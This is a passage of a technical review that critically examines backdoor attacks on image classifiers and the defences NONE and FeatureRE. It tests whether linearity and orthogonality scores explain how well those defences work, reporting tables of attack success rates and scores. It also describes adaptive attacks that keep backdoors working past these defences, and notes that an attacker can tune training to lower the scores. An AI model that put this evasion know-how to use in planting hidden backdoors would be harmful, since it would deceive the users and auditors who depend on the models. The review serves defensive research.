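A looser definition could exclude such cases, but a real backdoor region would still have some thickness, because a network's output scores change continuously with its input. If "airplane" leads by a clear margin when the third pixel is 0.9, it still leads when the pixel is 0.8999. Wang, Ding and colleagues accept this and describe real backdoors as relaxed versions of the ideal one, in which similar triggers also work and the ASR is below 100%. The alternatives may not all be close copies of the original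 trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports alternative triggers that still worked after defences in models trained on CIFAR and TinyImageNet.

Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane to see what a real backdoor region looks like. The points formed five clusters, one per class, and the trigger set the second coordinate to 0.6. The region the network assigned to the target label overlapped heavily with the line $x_2 = 0.6$, and matched it more closely as the share of poisoned data rose from 7.5% to 15%. This supports the relaxed version, though only for a trigger that fixes a single coordinate.

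### Where the picture of a single hyperplane breaks down

Wang, Ding and colleagues call the flat set a hyperplane. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane is a flat surface with $d-1$ dimensions, defined by one linear equation, such as a line in a plane or a plane in ordinary space. The name is right when the trigger fixes one value. If the three-pixel trigger also set the second pixel to 0.5, the triggered pictures would lie on a line, which is not a hyperplane in three dimensions.

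A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A 3 × 3 patch fixes 27 of them, so the images that contain it lie in a flat set (an affine subspace) with 3,045 dimensions, whereas a hyperplane would have 3,071. The difference matters to a defender because a single equation, which is enough to define a hyperplane, doesn't identify the patch. For example, all images with the patch have the same total brightness in those nine pixels, but so do many images without it.

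Finding a hyperplane that contains a sample of triggered images also means little. Any three points in ordinary space lie on a common plane, and likewise any 3,072 CIFAR-10 images lie on a common hyperplane. The 500 poisoned images in a typical attack would therefore lie on one whatever the trigger was, and so would 500 clean images. A useful hyperplane has to contain triggered images beyond those used to find it and exclude most clean images.

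Many triggers don't produce a flat set. If the attacker blends a second image into the picture at a strength of one fifth, each pixel becomes $0.8x + 0.2t$, which still varies but over a narrower range. In the three-pixel example, the blended pictures fill a smaller cube, not a slice. SIG adds the same wave to every image, which only shifts the cube, except for pixels that reach the limits of brightness. Warps and photo filters don't fix pixel values either, and Input-aware draws a different pattern for each image. The theorem covers none of these triggers, although Blend has one of the highest linearity scores in the 2024 study.

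### Flat inputs, flat boundaries and linear functions

The word "linearity" can refer to three separate claims in this literature:

- The triggered inputs lie on a flat set.
- The boundary between the backdoor's region and the other labels is flat.
- The network computes a linear function of its input in that region.

The first is true of any fixed patch, before anyone trains a network. It would be equally true of a model with no backdoor.

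For the second, suppose that the backdoor region in the three-pixel cube is a slab around $x_3 = 0.9$. The triggered pictures lie on the same plane whether the slab's upper and lower faces are flat or wavy. If the slab stops short of the top of the cube, clean pictures lie both above and below it, so no single plane can separate them from the triggered ones.

Zhang and colleagues conflate these two ideas. Their introduction describes a hyperplane that separates backdoor behaviour from clean behaviour. Their Definition 3.8 instead defines the "trojan boundary" as a hyperplane of triggered inputs inside the target label's region, so it cannot also be the border of that region.

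The two-dimensional experiment by Wang, Ding and colleagues gives a little evidence on the shape of the boundary. They also trained the network with DP-SGD, which limits the size of gradients and adds noise to them. The target label's region became much more irregular and the backdoor stopped working. They conclude that DP-SGD disables the backdoor by breaking up the flat region. But the network also misclassified many clean points, so the noise may have stopped it from learning fine detail of any kind.

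The third claim is independent of the first two. Suppose a network gives every picture on the plane $x_3 = 0.9$ an "airplane" score of $5 + |x_1 - x_2|$, and all other labels score less than 5. The network labels all these pictures "airplane", and they lie on a flat set, but the score is not linear because it has a crease where $x_1 = x_2$.

A network can be linear in places without having a backdoor. Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) estimates an upper limit on how many of these regions surround a given input, since a count for the whole space reveals little about any one neighbourhood. A small enough change to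 almost any ordinary photograph stays within a single region. Linearity can therefore distinguish a backdoor only if the network stays close to linear over larger changes than usual. The R² score in the 2024 study is a test of this kind, applied to part of the network.

### Why a trigger might push neurons into the linear range

The proposed mechanism starts from a single neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$, the pre-activation, and then applies ReLU. Suppose a triggered image gives $z = 5$. If small changes to the input move $z$ by up to 1 in either direction, the output moves by the same amount, and a straight line fits perfectly. Suppose instead that a clean image gives $z = 0.2$. Raising $z$ by 1 takes the output to 1.2, but lowering it by 1 takes the output only to 0. The response bends at $z = 0$, so a straight line fits poorly.

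If a trigger drives the pre-activations of all the neurons in a layer far above zero, none of them reaches the bend at zero in the activation function, and the whole layer behaves linearly. If this happens in successive layers, the part of the network they form also behaves linearly. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation and argue that backdoor behaviour produces large pre-activations.

A trigger might cause large activations because the sticker has to produce "airplane" whether the rest of the picture is a frog or a truck, so its effect must outweigh everything else in the image. But the network could achieve this in other ways, such as with moderate activations in many neurons or large weights on the "airplane" output. Linearity doesn't require large activations either, because a neuron whose input is far below zero outputs a constant, which is also linear.

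Wang, Ding and colleagues compared activations on clean and triggered images in two other architectures and in four late layers of ResNet-18. Activations were clearly higher on the triggered images in every case. This supports the first half of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the neurons stay away from the bend, which depends on how much $z$ varies as well as how high it is.

Zhang and colleagues also trained BadNets models with two other activation functions, Softplus ($\ln(1+e^z)$) and Tanhshrink ($z - \tanh z$), which are curved near zero but approach straight lines for large $z$. The final linearity scores were 0.99 and 0.98, compared with 0.99 for ReLU, as expected from the mechanism. A function such as $\tanh z$ would be a sharper test because it levels off at large values, so strong activations would hardly respond to changes in the input, but neither group tried one.

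### NONE: looking for linear neurons during training

NONE is a defence for someone who trains a network on data that may contain poison. The defender controls the training, and the attacker only supplies data. The method has three steps:

1. Find suspect neurons. If a neuron's pre-activation is almost always positive, ReLU never bends its response, so the neuron is effectively linear. NONE ranks the neurons in each layer by how often they are active and marks the top 3%.
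2. Drop suspect images. For the neurons it examines, NONE splits the activations over the training set into a low group and a high group. It treats the low group as normal and discards images whose activations fall well outside the normal range.
3. Reset the suspect neurons and train them again on the remaining images.

NONE splits a neuron's activations into two groups. It tests each possible cut-off and keeps the one that gives the least spread within the groups relative to the distance between their averages. For activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 4.0 and 4.2, the cut-off falls between 0.3 and 4.0.

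The first step fits poorly with the idea of a neuron that detects stickers, because such a neuron is inactive on clean images. If 5% of the training images carry the sticker, the neuron is active on about 5% of the training images and would rank near the bottom. In their experiments, Wang, Ding and colleagues instead grouped images by whether the network's output probability was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and ranked neurons by the gap between the two groups. This rule could pick out a sticker detector, but it does not measure linearity directly.

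The results are strong all the same. The next table gives NONE's results for six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR, no defence | Clean accuracy, NONE | ASR, NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.1% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 1.1% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.7% | 83.4% | 94.0% | 2.1% |
| Blend | 94.6% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| SIG | 94.3% | 99.1% | 93.8% | 1.1% |
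| Photo filter | 91.1% | 99.3% | 89.9% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 94.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 0.7% |

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 99.65% to 1.98%, clean accuracy fell by less than two points, and training took 14% longer.

The theorem doesn't apply to Blend, SIG, filters or WaNet, yet NONE works about as well against them as against BadNets, so flat sets of pixels cannot be the reason for NONE's success. A simpler explanation is that many kinds of poisoned images produce unusually high activations in a few neurons, so a method that removes outliers catches them.

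An experiment that varied the number of neurons used in the second step fits this. Against a trigger that moved each image to the next label in the list, rather than to one fixed target, NONE left an ASR of about 1% when it examined up to 10% of each layer's neurons. The ASR was 41% when it examined 30% of them and 72% when it examined them all. The extra neurons added noise, which suggests that only a minority of each layer's neurons separated poisoned images from clean ones.

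The paper's comparison with NAD is a reason for caution about removal results in general. In this paper, NAD cut SIG's ASR to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by six points. In the 2024 study, it left SIG's ASR at 96.5% and lowered clean accuracy very little. The difference may come from how aggressively each team applied NAD, and any theory that explains one of these results would also have to explain the other.

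NONE is less effective against natural backdoors, which are small patterns that force a label in a model trained on clean data. It cut their success rate from 88% to 34% on one architecture and from 72% to 31% on another, but clean accuracy fell by four and nine points respectively. Five other defences left the success rate above 60% in every case.

NONE also fails against an attacker who controls the training. Wang, Ding and colleagues simulated such an attacker by fine-tuning a clean model on poisoned data, with a penalty for any difference between the activations on an image with and without the trigger. After they applied NONE to the finished model, the ASR was still 68% with the weakest penalty and 95% with the strongest. They expected the penalty to make the model less linear but did not measure whether it did. The result supports the outlier explanation at least as well as the linearity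 one, because the penalty removes the difference in activations that NONE is designed to detect.

### FeatureRE: flatness inside the network

A warp doesn't set any pixels to fixed values, but it might have a fixed effect deeper in the network. If a layer contains neurons that respond to the warp, their activations could be similar for a warped frog and a warped truck. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for the hyperplane in features, the activations at an inner layer, instead of in pixels. Their method, FeatureRE, applies trigger inversion to finished models and needs ten clean images per class.

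They call the backdoor's activations "orthogonal" to the others, meaning that changing the picture's other content does not affect the backdoor. Here the term does not refer to the angle between gradients.

The linearity claim is supported only by plots, not a theorem. The plots come from ResNet-18 models with six attacks, including BadNets, SIG, WaNet and Input-aware. Two axes of each plot show the main directions in which clean images vary at the last convolutional layer. The third shows the overall size of the activations in the 3% of neurons that matter most to the backdoor. Triggered images have similar values on the third axis and appear to form a horizontal plane, while clean images do not.

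The plots are weaker evidence than they look. Wang, Mei and colleagues chose the neurons for the third axis because they respond to the trigger, so some separation is built in. The axis also reduces many activations to a single length. For example, activations of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. Images at the same height could therefore have activations that lie on a sphere rather than a flat surface.

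FeatureRE then searches for a flat set of features that forces a label. Split the network into a first part $A$, which turns an image into features $a = A(x)$, and a second part $B$, which turns features into a label. (This $A$ is a network, not the matrix in the earlier theorem.) The method looks for a mask $m$ over the features and an image transformation $F$ that

$$\text{minimise}\quad L\bigl(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\; y_t\bigr),$$

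where $y_t$ is the suspected target label and $t$ is the average of the masked features over the transformed images. The formula replaces the masked features of an ordinary image with fixed values, just as a sticker replaces pixels, and asks how easily this produces the target label.

Without limits, the search could accept almost any features, so it has three constraints. The transformed image must resemble the original, the masked features must be nearly the same for all transformed images, and the mask may cover at most about 5% of the features. The second constraint is a computable form of the flatness assumption. $F$ is a small neural network, so it can imitate a warp or a filter. For each possible pair of original and target labels, the search alternates between updating $F$ and $m$. It flags the model if the replaced features produce the target label more than 80% of the time.

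Wang, Mei and colleagues tested detection on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 20 of each for every CIFAR-10 attack and 10 of each for the other data sets. Guessing would score 50%. FeatureRE averaged 93% in these 2022 results. On CIFAR-10, its advantage was largest for triggers that do not fix the same pixels in every image:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% | 98% |
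| Photo filter | 83% | 93% |
| WaNet | 78% | 93% |
| Input-aware | 58% | 95% |

In a smaller test, FeatureRE also flagged all ten SIG models, with one false alarm among ten clean models. All three model detectors in the 2024 study, which did not include FeatureRE, missed SIG. This suggests that the difficulty of detecting SIG depends on how a method searches.

To remove a backdoor, FeatureRE reverses the sign of the activations under the mask. Over five combinations of attack and data set, this cut the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.2 points. NAD, limited to the same ten images per class, left an average ASR of 40%. Since the mask came from the search for a flat set, the result is good evidence that the search finds neurons the backdoor depends on. It is weaker evidence that their activations are flat, because reversing the sign of any neurons that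 carry the backdoor might break it.

Detection accuracy also depended on where the model was split, averaging 86.5% at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% at the last. Wang, Mei and colleagues explain that deeper layers separate features more cleanly, and argue that any successful backdoor must produce a flat set by the last convolutional layer. Their own adaptive attack casts doubt on this argument. When they trained models to mix backdoor features with clean ones, FeatureRE's accuracy dropped to 65%, yet the backdoors still worked, with an average ASR of 94%. The models' clean accuracy was 87%, seven points lower than that of ordinary BadNets models.

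### Proposition 3.9 and its proof

Zhang and colleagues propose (Proposition 3.9) that a well-poisoned model with an ASR near 100% has a hyperplane $\{Wx - b = 0\}$ that can "capture" the backdoor's behaviour. In their two-stage account of training, the hyperplane forms while the network learns the backdoor and persists while it learns the clean task.

They do not define "capture". If it means only that triggered inputs lie on the hyperplane, the claim is true of any fixed patch, whatever the network has learned, because the patch fixes the value of each pixel it covers, and fixing even one pixel's value defines a hyperplane. If it means that the network is linear there, the claim needs a proof that starts from the network.

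The published proof is one paragraph long. It treats the network as alternating linear steps and ReLUs, and uses the fact that a ReLU is either zero or linear. It then relies on the scores measured in the experiments, which show that the neurons responsible for the backdoor form a highly linear sub-network. Finally, it assumes that training this sub-network does not overlap or conflict with training the rest, and concludes that the sub-network stays linear.

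The proof therefore assumes that the backdoor is linear, based on the same measurements that the proposition is supposed to explain. No step derives a hyperplane from the poisoned data or from a high attack success rate.

The argument for persistence also has a gap. It relies on the orthogonality theorems, which, even if they hold, cover only the network's outputs on triggered images. Linearity concerns how the outputs change with the inputs, and a function's slope around certain points can change while its values at those points stay the same.

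In one experiment, linearity lasted without near-orthogonal gradients. With Softplus in place of ReLU, the final angle between the gradients was only 47°, well below the roughly 70° that Zhang and colleagues count as orthogonal. The linearity score was still 0.99 at both stages of training, and the final ASR was 100%. The orthogonality that the proof relies on was therefore probably not what preserved linearity in that model.

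SIG has an ASR above 99%, so the proposition should apply to it, yet its linearity score is only 0.77. Either SIG is a counterexample to the proposition, or the score does not measure what the proposition describes, in which case the high scores of other attacks cannot support the proof.

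## How the two scores are computed, and what values they take

The orthogonality score is the angle between two gradients, and the linearity score is the R² of a straight-line fit inside the network. Researchers compute both on a trained model, using short procedures that do not calculate the quantities in the theorems.

### The angle between two average gradients

Zhang and colleagues define the orthogonality score as

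$$\text{Orth} = \arccos\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert},$$

where $g_b$ is the average gradient of the loss on the backdoor task and $g_c$ is the average gradient on the clean task. They compute it in four steps:

1. Pick 1,024 clean images and 1,024 triggered images at random.
2. Feed both batches into the model and calculate the average gradient for each, across the whole network.
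3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two averages.
4. Take the arccosine to get the angle. (The paper describes the result as radians, but the values are in degrees.)

For example, in a network with three weights and batches of two images, the clean images might have the gradients (4, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), which average to (3, 0, 0). The triggered images might have the gradients (1, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 2), which average to (1, 2, 2). Both averages have length 3 and their dot product is 3, so the cosine is 3/9, or 0.33, and the score is 70.5°.

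In this example, the angle between a single clean gradient and a single triggered one ranges from 60° to 97°, depending on the pair. The score doesn't show this variation because it uses average gradients. The four dot products are 7, 5, 1 and −1, and the dot product of the averages is their mean, 3. Positive and negative overlaps can therefore cancel in the score, but not in the bound in Lemma 3.7, which squares the dot product of each pair before adding them up. Two average gradients may be exactly at right angles while many of the individual pairs overlap strongly, and the lemma would then give no assurance that the backdoor survives.

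The published formula does not quite match the four steps. It compares a gradient at the weights from the end of the backdoor stage, $L(\theta_b^\star)$, with one at the weights from the end of the clean stage, $L(\theta_c^\star)$, while the steps use a single model for both batches. The results suggest that Zhang and colleagues followed the steps, because they report one angle at epoch 10 and another at epoch 100, and comparing the two stages would give only one angle per attack. Although they say they follow Mirzadeh and colleagues, that earlier work compared gradients at different weights, so the angles in the two papers measure different things.

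It is also unclear how Zhang and colleagues combine the layers. They write only of an average gradient "across the entire model", which could mean that they joined the gradients of all layers into one long vector, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, or that they averaged over layers. The choice matters when some layers have much larger gradients than others. Suppose that both gradients are (10, 0) in one layer, and that they are (0, 1) and (1, 0) in another. The angles within the two layers are 0° and 90°, which average 45°. The joined vectors are only 8° apart, because the first layer's gradients are much larger.

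### Is 70 degrees orthogonal?

Zhang and colleagues write that an angle of about 70° generally counts as orthogonal in a deep network because of the network's complexity. They cite Mirzadeh and colleagues, but the text of that paper gives no such threshold. It reports that the angle stays closer to 90° in wider networks. Its one formal condition for near-orthogonal gradients limits their dot product, which depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. The 70° convention therefore has no support beyond Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study.

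If the angle is $\theta$, a small training step on clean images changes the backdoor loss by $\cos\theta$ times as much as a step of the same length straight down the backdoor gradient. BadNets has the largest angle in the study's main comparison of attacks, 78.79°, which gives a cosine of 0.19. At 70° the cosine is 0.34, so a clean step has about a third of the greatest possible effect on the backdoor loss. Composite has an angle of 42.95° and a cosine of 0.73.

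Random vectors provide another comparison. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, this is 0.0003, and nearly all random pairs would lie within a twentieth of a degree of 90°. A cosine of 0.19 is hundreds of times larger. By this standard, even the BadNets gradients overlap substantially, and "orthogonal" can only mean that they overlap less than those of some other attacks.

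Even with the cut-off at 70°, the results support the theory less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that most attacks tend towards orthogonality in both stages of training. At epoch 10, when the backdoor stage has supposedly ended, only BadNets is above 70°. At epoch 100, seven of the 13 attacks they scored are above 70°, and an eighth is at 69.96°.

### How much of the angle is noise?

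A batch of 1,024 images gives only an estimate of the average gradient, and errors in the estimate push the angle towards 90°. Suppose the true average gradient for some kind of image has length 1, and the random choice of images adds an error also of length 1. In millions of dimensions, the errors of two separate batches are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true gradient. The dot product of the two estimates is then about 1 and each has a length of about $\sqrt2$, so the cosine is about 1/2 and the angle about 60°, even though both batches contain the same kind of image. With errors half as long, the angle would be about 37°.

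This could matter most late in training. The average gradient approaches zero as the network fits its data, but individual images can still have sizeable gradients that mostly cancel out. The relative error then grows, and so does the angle. From epoch 10 to epoch 100, the angle rose for 12 of the 13 attacks (all but Instagram) and for the clean model, where it went from 31.07° to 42.27°. Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise as the two tasks becoming more orthogonal as the network converges, but some of it may be sampling error.

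A simple control would be to measure the angle between two batches of clean images in the same model. An angle of 70° between clean and triggered images would be informative if the clean batches were 10° apart, but much less informative if they were 60° apart. The study does not report this control or how much the score varies from batch to batch.

The clean model's score is hard to interpret because the model has no backdoor task, and the paper does not specify which trigger or labels were used to compute the second gradient. If the images kept their true labels, both batches pose nearly the same task, and the angle should be small. In that case, 42.27° may be mostly error, since two batches of ordinary images would give this angle if the error in each gradient were about 0.6 times as long as the true gradient.

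Full convergence would also produce a very different score. At an exact minimum of the loss on the mixed training set, the clean and poisoned gradients, weighted by the number of images, add up to zero, so they point in opposite directions, at 180°, unless both are zero. The reported angles are far from 180°, so either the networks had not reached such a minimum, weight decay shifted the balance, or the images came from outside the training set. The angle therefore depends partly on when training stopped and on where the images came from.

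### Choosing the compromised neurons

The linearity score applies only to the compromised sub-network, so the first step is to find the neurons in it. Zhang and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer by their Shapley values on poisoned images.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose two neurons affect the "airplane" score. The score is 0 with both switched off, 2 with only the first on, 4 with only the second on, and 10 with both on. The first neuron adds 2 if it is switched on first and 6 if it is switched on second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. By the same reasoning, the second neuron's value is 6, and the two values add up to 10. An exact calculation requires the score for every combination of neurons, and a layer with 64 neurons has about 18 billion billion combinations, so practical methods approximate the values.

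The neurons in the top 3% count as compromised. In a convolutional network, a neuron here means a channel, which is a detector that the layer applies at every position in the image. ResNet-18's main layers have between 64 and 512 channels, so the top 3% is about two channels in the narrowest layers and 15 in the widest. NONE and the plots for FeatureRE also used 3%, but Zhang and colleagues do not test whether a different percentage would change their scores.

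This step selects the top 3% of neurons, so it identifies a "compromised" sub-network even in a model without a backdoor. It also favours neurons that are strongly active on the images in question. The paper describes the chosen neurons both as those that contribute most and as those with the highest activations, but a very active neuron can have little effect on the output. A histogram in the paper shows that the chosen neurons have extremely large activations. Since ReLU is exactly linear for positive inputs, choosing strongly active neurons in itself raises the linearity score. This effect cannot explain the whole score, because the clean model gets only 0.47, but the study does not measure its size.

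For each image, each chosen channel produces a grid of activations, one per position. The method keeps only the largest activation in each grid, which leaves one number per channel. For example, a grid of 0, 0, 1 and 3 is reduced to 3.

Taking a maximum can itself make a linear relationship nonlinear. Suppose a channel's two highest activations are 3.0 in one corner and 2.9 in another, and noise lowers the first by 0.5. The maximum drops by only 0.1, because the second activation is now the highest. A sticker in a fixed place should usually produce its peak there, but the peak for a warp, a photo filter or SIG's stripes could move around the picture. That would lower the linearity score for reasons unrelated to how the network represents the backdoor. This is unlikely to be the main reason for low scores, though, because Blend also covers the whole picture and scores 1.00.

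### From added noise to R²

With the neurons chosen, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise, random numbers that follow a bell curve, to the inputs of the sub-network. At each layer they record the change in the input, $\Delta\gamma$, and the change in the output, $\Delta\rho$. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the second from the first. Their formula is

$$\text{Linear} = LR(\Delta\gamma, \Delta\rho),$$

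where $LR$ stands for the regression and the score is its R²:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(\Delta\rho_i-\widehat{\Delta\rho}_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(\Delta\rho_i-\overline{\Delta\rho}\bigr)^2}.$$

Here $\widehat{\Delta\rho}_i$ is the change that the fitted line predicts for the $i$-th measurement, and $\overline{\Delta\rho}$ is the average change. The fraction is the share of the variation that the line does not account for.

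A single ReLU neuron shows what this measures. Let its input be $\mu+\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the average input and $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a line with one input, R² is the squared correlation between input and output, which works out as

$$R^2=\frac{\Phi(\mu)^2}{\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\max(0,\mu+\varepsilon)\bigr]},$$

where $\Phi(\mu)$ is the probability that the neuron is active, meaning that its input is above zero. When $\mu=0$, this probability is 1/2 and the variance of the output is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}$, or 0.341. R² is therefore 0.25/0.341, or 0.73. The same calculation for other averages gives:

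| Average input | Share of the time active | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0.09 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.99 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 1.00 |

R² rises with how often the neuron is active. In this simple model, the clean network's 0.47 corresponds to a neuron that is active about a quarter of the time, and BadNets' 0.99 to one that is almost always active. A real layer has many neurons and other operations, but the weights in a ReLU network act linearly, so most of the nonlinearity comes from neurons switching on and off.

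R² also depends on the ratio of a neuron's average input to the strength of the noise. A neuron with an average input of 2 has an R² of 0.99 when the standard deviation of the noise is 1, and 0.86 when it is 4. With very weak noise, almost any active neuron scores 1.00, because every ReLU network is linear over small enough changes. Zhang and colleagues do not report the strength of the noise or explain how they combine the layers into one score. Scores from the same procedure can still be compared with each other, but a single score such as 0.99 can't be interpreted on its own.

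The linearity score therefore measures whether the chosen neurons stay active under noise, not the shape of the boundary around the backdoor's region. Suppose a network outputs "airplane" whenever a certain neuron's activation is above 2, and the trigger raises it to 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 takes the activation below 2 about once in 740 tries. Nearly all the measurements come from well inside the region, so they would be the same whether its edge were flat, curved or jagged.

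Natural features can also produce a high score. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to blue sky would stay active in the same way on ordinary pictures of airplanes. A useful control would apply the whole procedure to a natural class, choosing and scoring the neurons that matter most for clean airplane images. The study reports only the clean model as a control, and does not specify which images it used to choose that model's neurons.

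### The scores of thirteen attacks

The next table lists the scores at epoch 100 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, sorted by angle. The cosines are calculated from the published angles.

| Attack | Family | Orthogonality | Cosine | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 78.79° | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| TrojanNN | patch | 75.24° | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic | patch | 73.83° | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Lira | invisible | 72.78° | 0.30 | 1.00 |
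| Blend | blend | 72.63° | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SIG | blend | 72.16° | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Input-aware | patch | 70.72° | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Invisible | invisible | 69.96° | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | invisible | 65.44° | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| DFST | filter | 64.47° | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Instagram | filter | 62.41° | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Reflection | blend | 61.03° | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Composite | composite | 42.95° | 0.73 | 0.68 |
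| Clean model | – | 42.27° | 0.74 | 0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues write in the paper and on their project page that they scored 14 attacks, but the paper's table lists scores for only 13, with none for the clean-label attack.

Seven of the thirteen attacks have linearity scores of 0.99 or 1.00, and the other six range from 0.68 to 0.88. The differences among the top seven are no larger than rounding, so the score can't be used to rank them. All seven had reached at least 0.99 by epoch 10. The other six changed more during training. Instagram rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Reflection from 0.76 to 0.88, while Composite fell from 0.72 to 0.68.

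The angles are spread more evenly, except for Composite's, which is 18° below the next lowest attack's and within a degree of the clean model's. This is expected, since Composite's trigger is made of ordinary features.

Zhang and colleagues remark that the six attacks with linearity below 0.9 also have angles below 65°, but in their own figures two of the six do not. WaNet exceeds 65° by less than half a degree, which hardly matters. SIG is a real exception, with an angle of 72.16°, almost the same as Blend's, and the second lowest linearity of all the attacks. SIG is unusually informative because it is the only attack in the table with low linearity and an angle above 70°.

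Patch triggers generally score higher on both measures than filter, invisible and composite triggers, as they write. Their same claim about blend triggers is also doubtful, because the three blend attacks average 68.6° and 0.88, while the three invisible attacks average 69.4° and 0.94. Reflection and SIG lower the blend averages, so an attack's family is a poor guide to its scores.

The rank correlation between the two scores across the 13 attacks is 0.64, so they overlap but are not interchangeable. The correlation is sensitive to single attacks, rising to 0.72 without SIG and falling to 0.54 without Composite. Because the scores are correlated, any test that links a defence's results to one score will partly reflect the other, and 13 attacks are too few to separate their effects reliably.

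There is also a question of how repeatable the scores are. The table gives one value per attack, with no range over repeated training runs. Two of the study's other experiments allow a rough check, because each includes models with 10% of the training set poisoned and, as far as the description goes, ordinary training otherwise:

| Trigger | Angle, first experiment | Angle, second experiment | Linearity, first / second |
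|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 78.99° | 78.62° | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Blend | 72.82° | 78.64° | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| WaNet | 59.79° | 73.76° | 0.93 / 0.94 |

The angle for WaNet can change by 14° from one training run to the next, unless the two experiments differ in some unreported setting. Most of the attacks in the main table lie within 14° of each other, so a second run could easily change their order by angle. Linearity varies far less across these models, but it does depend on how the attacker trains the model. These models used WaNet's warp without its special training procedure and scored above 0.9, while the full attack scores 0.82 in the main table.

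### The same attack on other networks

Each score is computed for a trained model, and the same trigger can get very different scores in different networks. Zhang and colleagues trained BadNets models with several designs, and the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99% in every model.

| Network and data | Epoch | Clean accuracy | Orthogonality | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 85 | 89% | 59.71° | 0.99 |
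| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 90 | 90% | 68.53° | 0.99 |
| 8 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 91% | 76.19° | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 (an older, simpler design), CIFAR-10 | 110 | 92% | 75.38° | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 94% | 78.79° | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 with Tanhshrink, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89% | 76.73° | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18 with Softplus, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 87% | 47.07° | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 50 | 96% | 80.79° | 0.99 |

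Linearity barely changes across networks, while the angle varies over a range of 34°. The angles of all the attacks in the main table except Composite fall within an 18° range, so the choice of network can affect the angle more than the choice of attack does. BadNets is the standard example of an orthogonal attack, but its angle in the four-layer network is lower than Reflection's in ResNet-18. A fixed threshold such as 70° would class the same sticker backdoor as orthogonal in one network and not in another.

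The angle rises from 59.71° with four convolutional layers to 76.19° with eight. However, the larger networks also trained for longer and were slightly more accurate, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of size.

The way gradients form may explain the large drop with Softplus. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by an error signal passed back from the output. The cosine between two single images' gradients in that layer is therefore the cosine between their incoming activations multiplied by the cosine between their error signals. ReLU and Softplus never produce negative activations, so even unrelated images have overlapping activations. If the pre-activations are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the cosine between two images' activations is about 0.32 for ReLU and 0.71 for Softplus. The Softplus value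 is higher because Softplus gives a positive output where ReLU gives zero.

This fits the direction of the change, and it also shows that random vectors, whose entries are negative as often as positive, are too strict a baseline for such networks. A cosine of 0.32 corresponds to 71°, so two unrelated images could give an angle near 70° in a ReLU layer if their error signals were aligned. But the argument is incomplete, because Tanhshrink's angle is slightly lower than ReLU's even though its outputs are negative as often as positive, which makes the expected overlap in activations zero. Averages over 1,024 images may also behave differently from single pairs.

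These models offer a good test of whether a low angle makes a backdoor hard to remove. If it does, a BadNets backdoor should be harder to remove from the Softplus network (47°) than from the ordinary one (79°). The trigger, the data and the number of layers are the same in both. Zhang and colleagues report no defence results for the Softplus model or for the networks with four to eight layers.

Most of the defences were run on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but only BadNets has published scores on GTSRB. For the other attacks, the GTSRB defence results can only be compared with the CIFAR-10 scores. That comparison is weak because the angle varies so much between networks.

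### Who can compute the scores

Both scores require access to the model's internals and a supply of triggered images. The orthogonality score also requires the target label, because the backdoor loss compares the model's output with it. The poisoned training images may be too few. CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning contains only about 500 of them, fewer than the 1,024 in a batch, so computing the angle requires applying the trigger to more images.

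The attacker has all of this, and so does a researcher who planted the backdoor to study it. A customer who has downloaded a suspicious model has the weights but no trigger. He could try to reconstruct the trigger by inversion, but the scores would then depend on the detection method they are supposed to assess. For example, Neural Cleanse, Pixel and ABS all failed to flag SIG, so they provide no reliable trigger from which to compute its low linearity.

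The scores can therefore help researchers compare known attacks and help defenders guess which kinds of backdoor a defence might miss. An attacker can also measure both scores while training the model, and adjust the training until they fall.

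## Clusters, activation directions and trigger directions: what the scores do not measure

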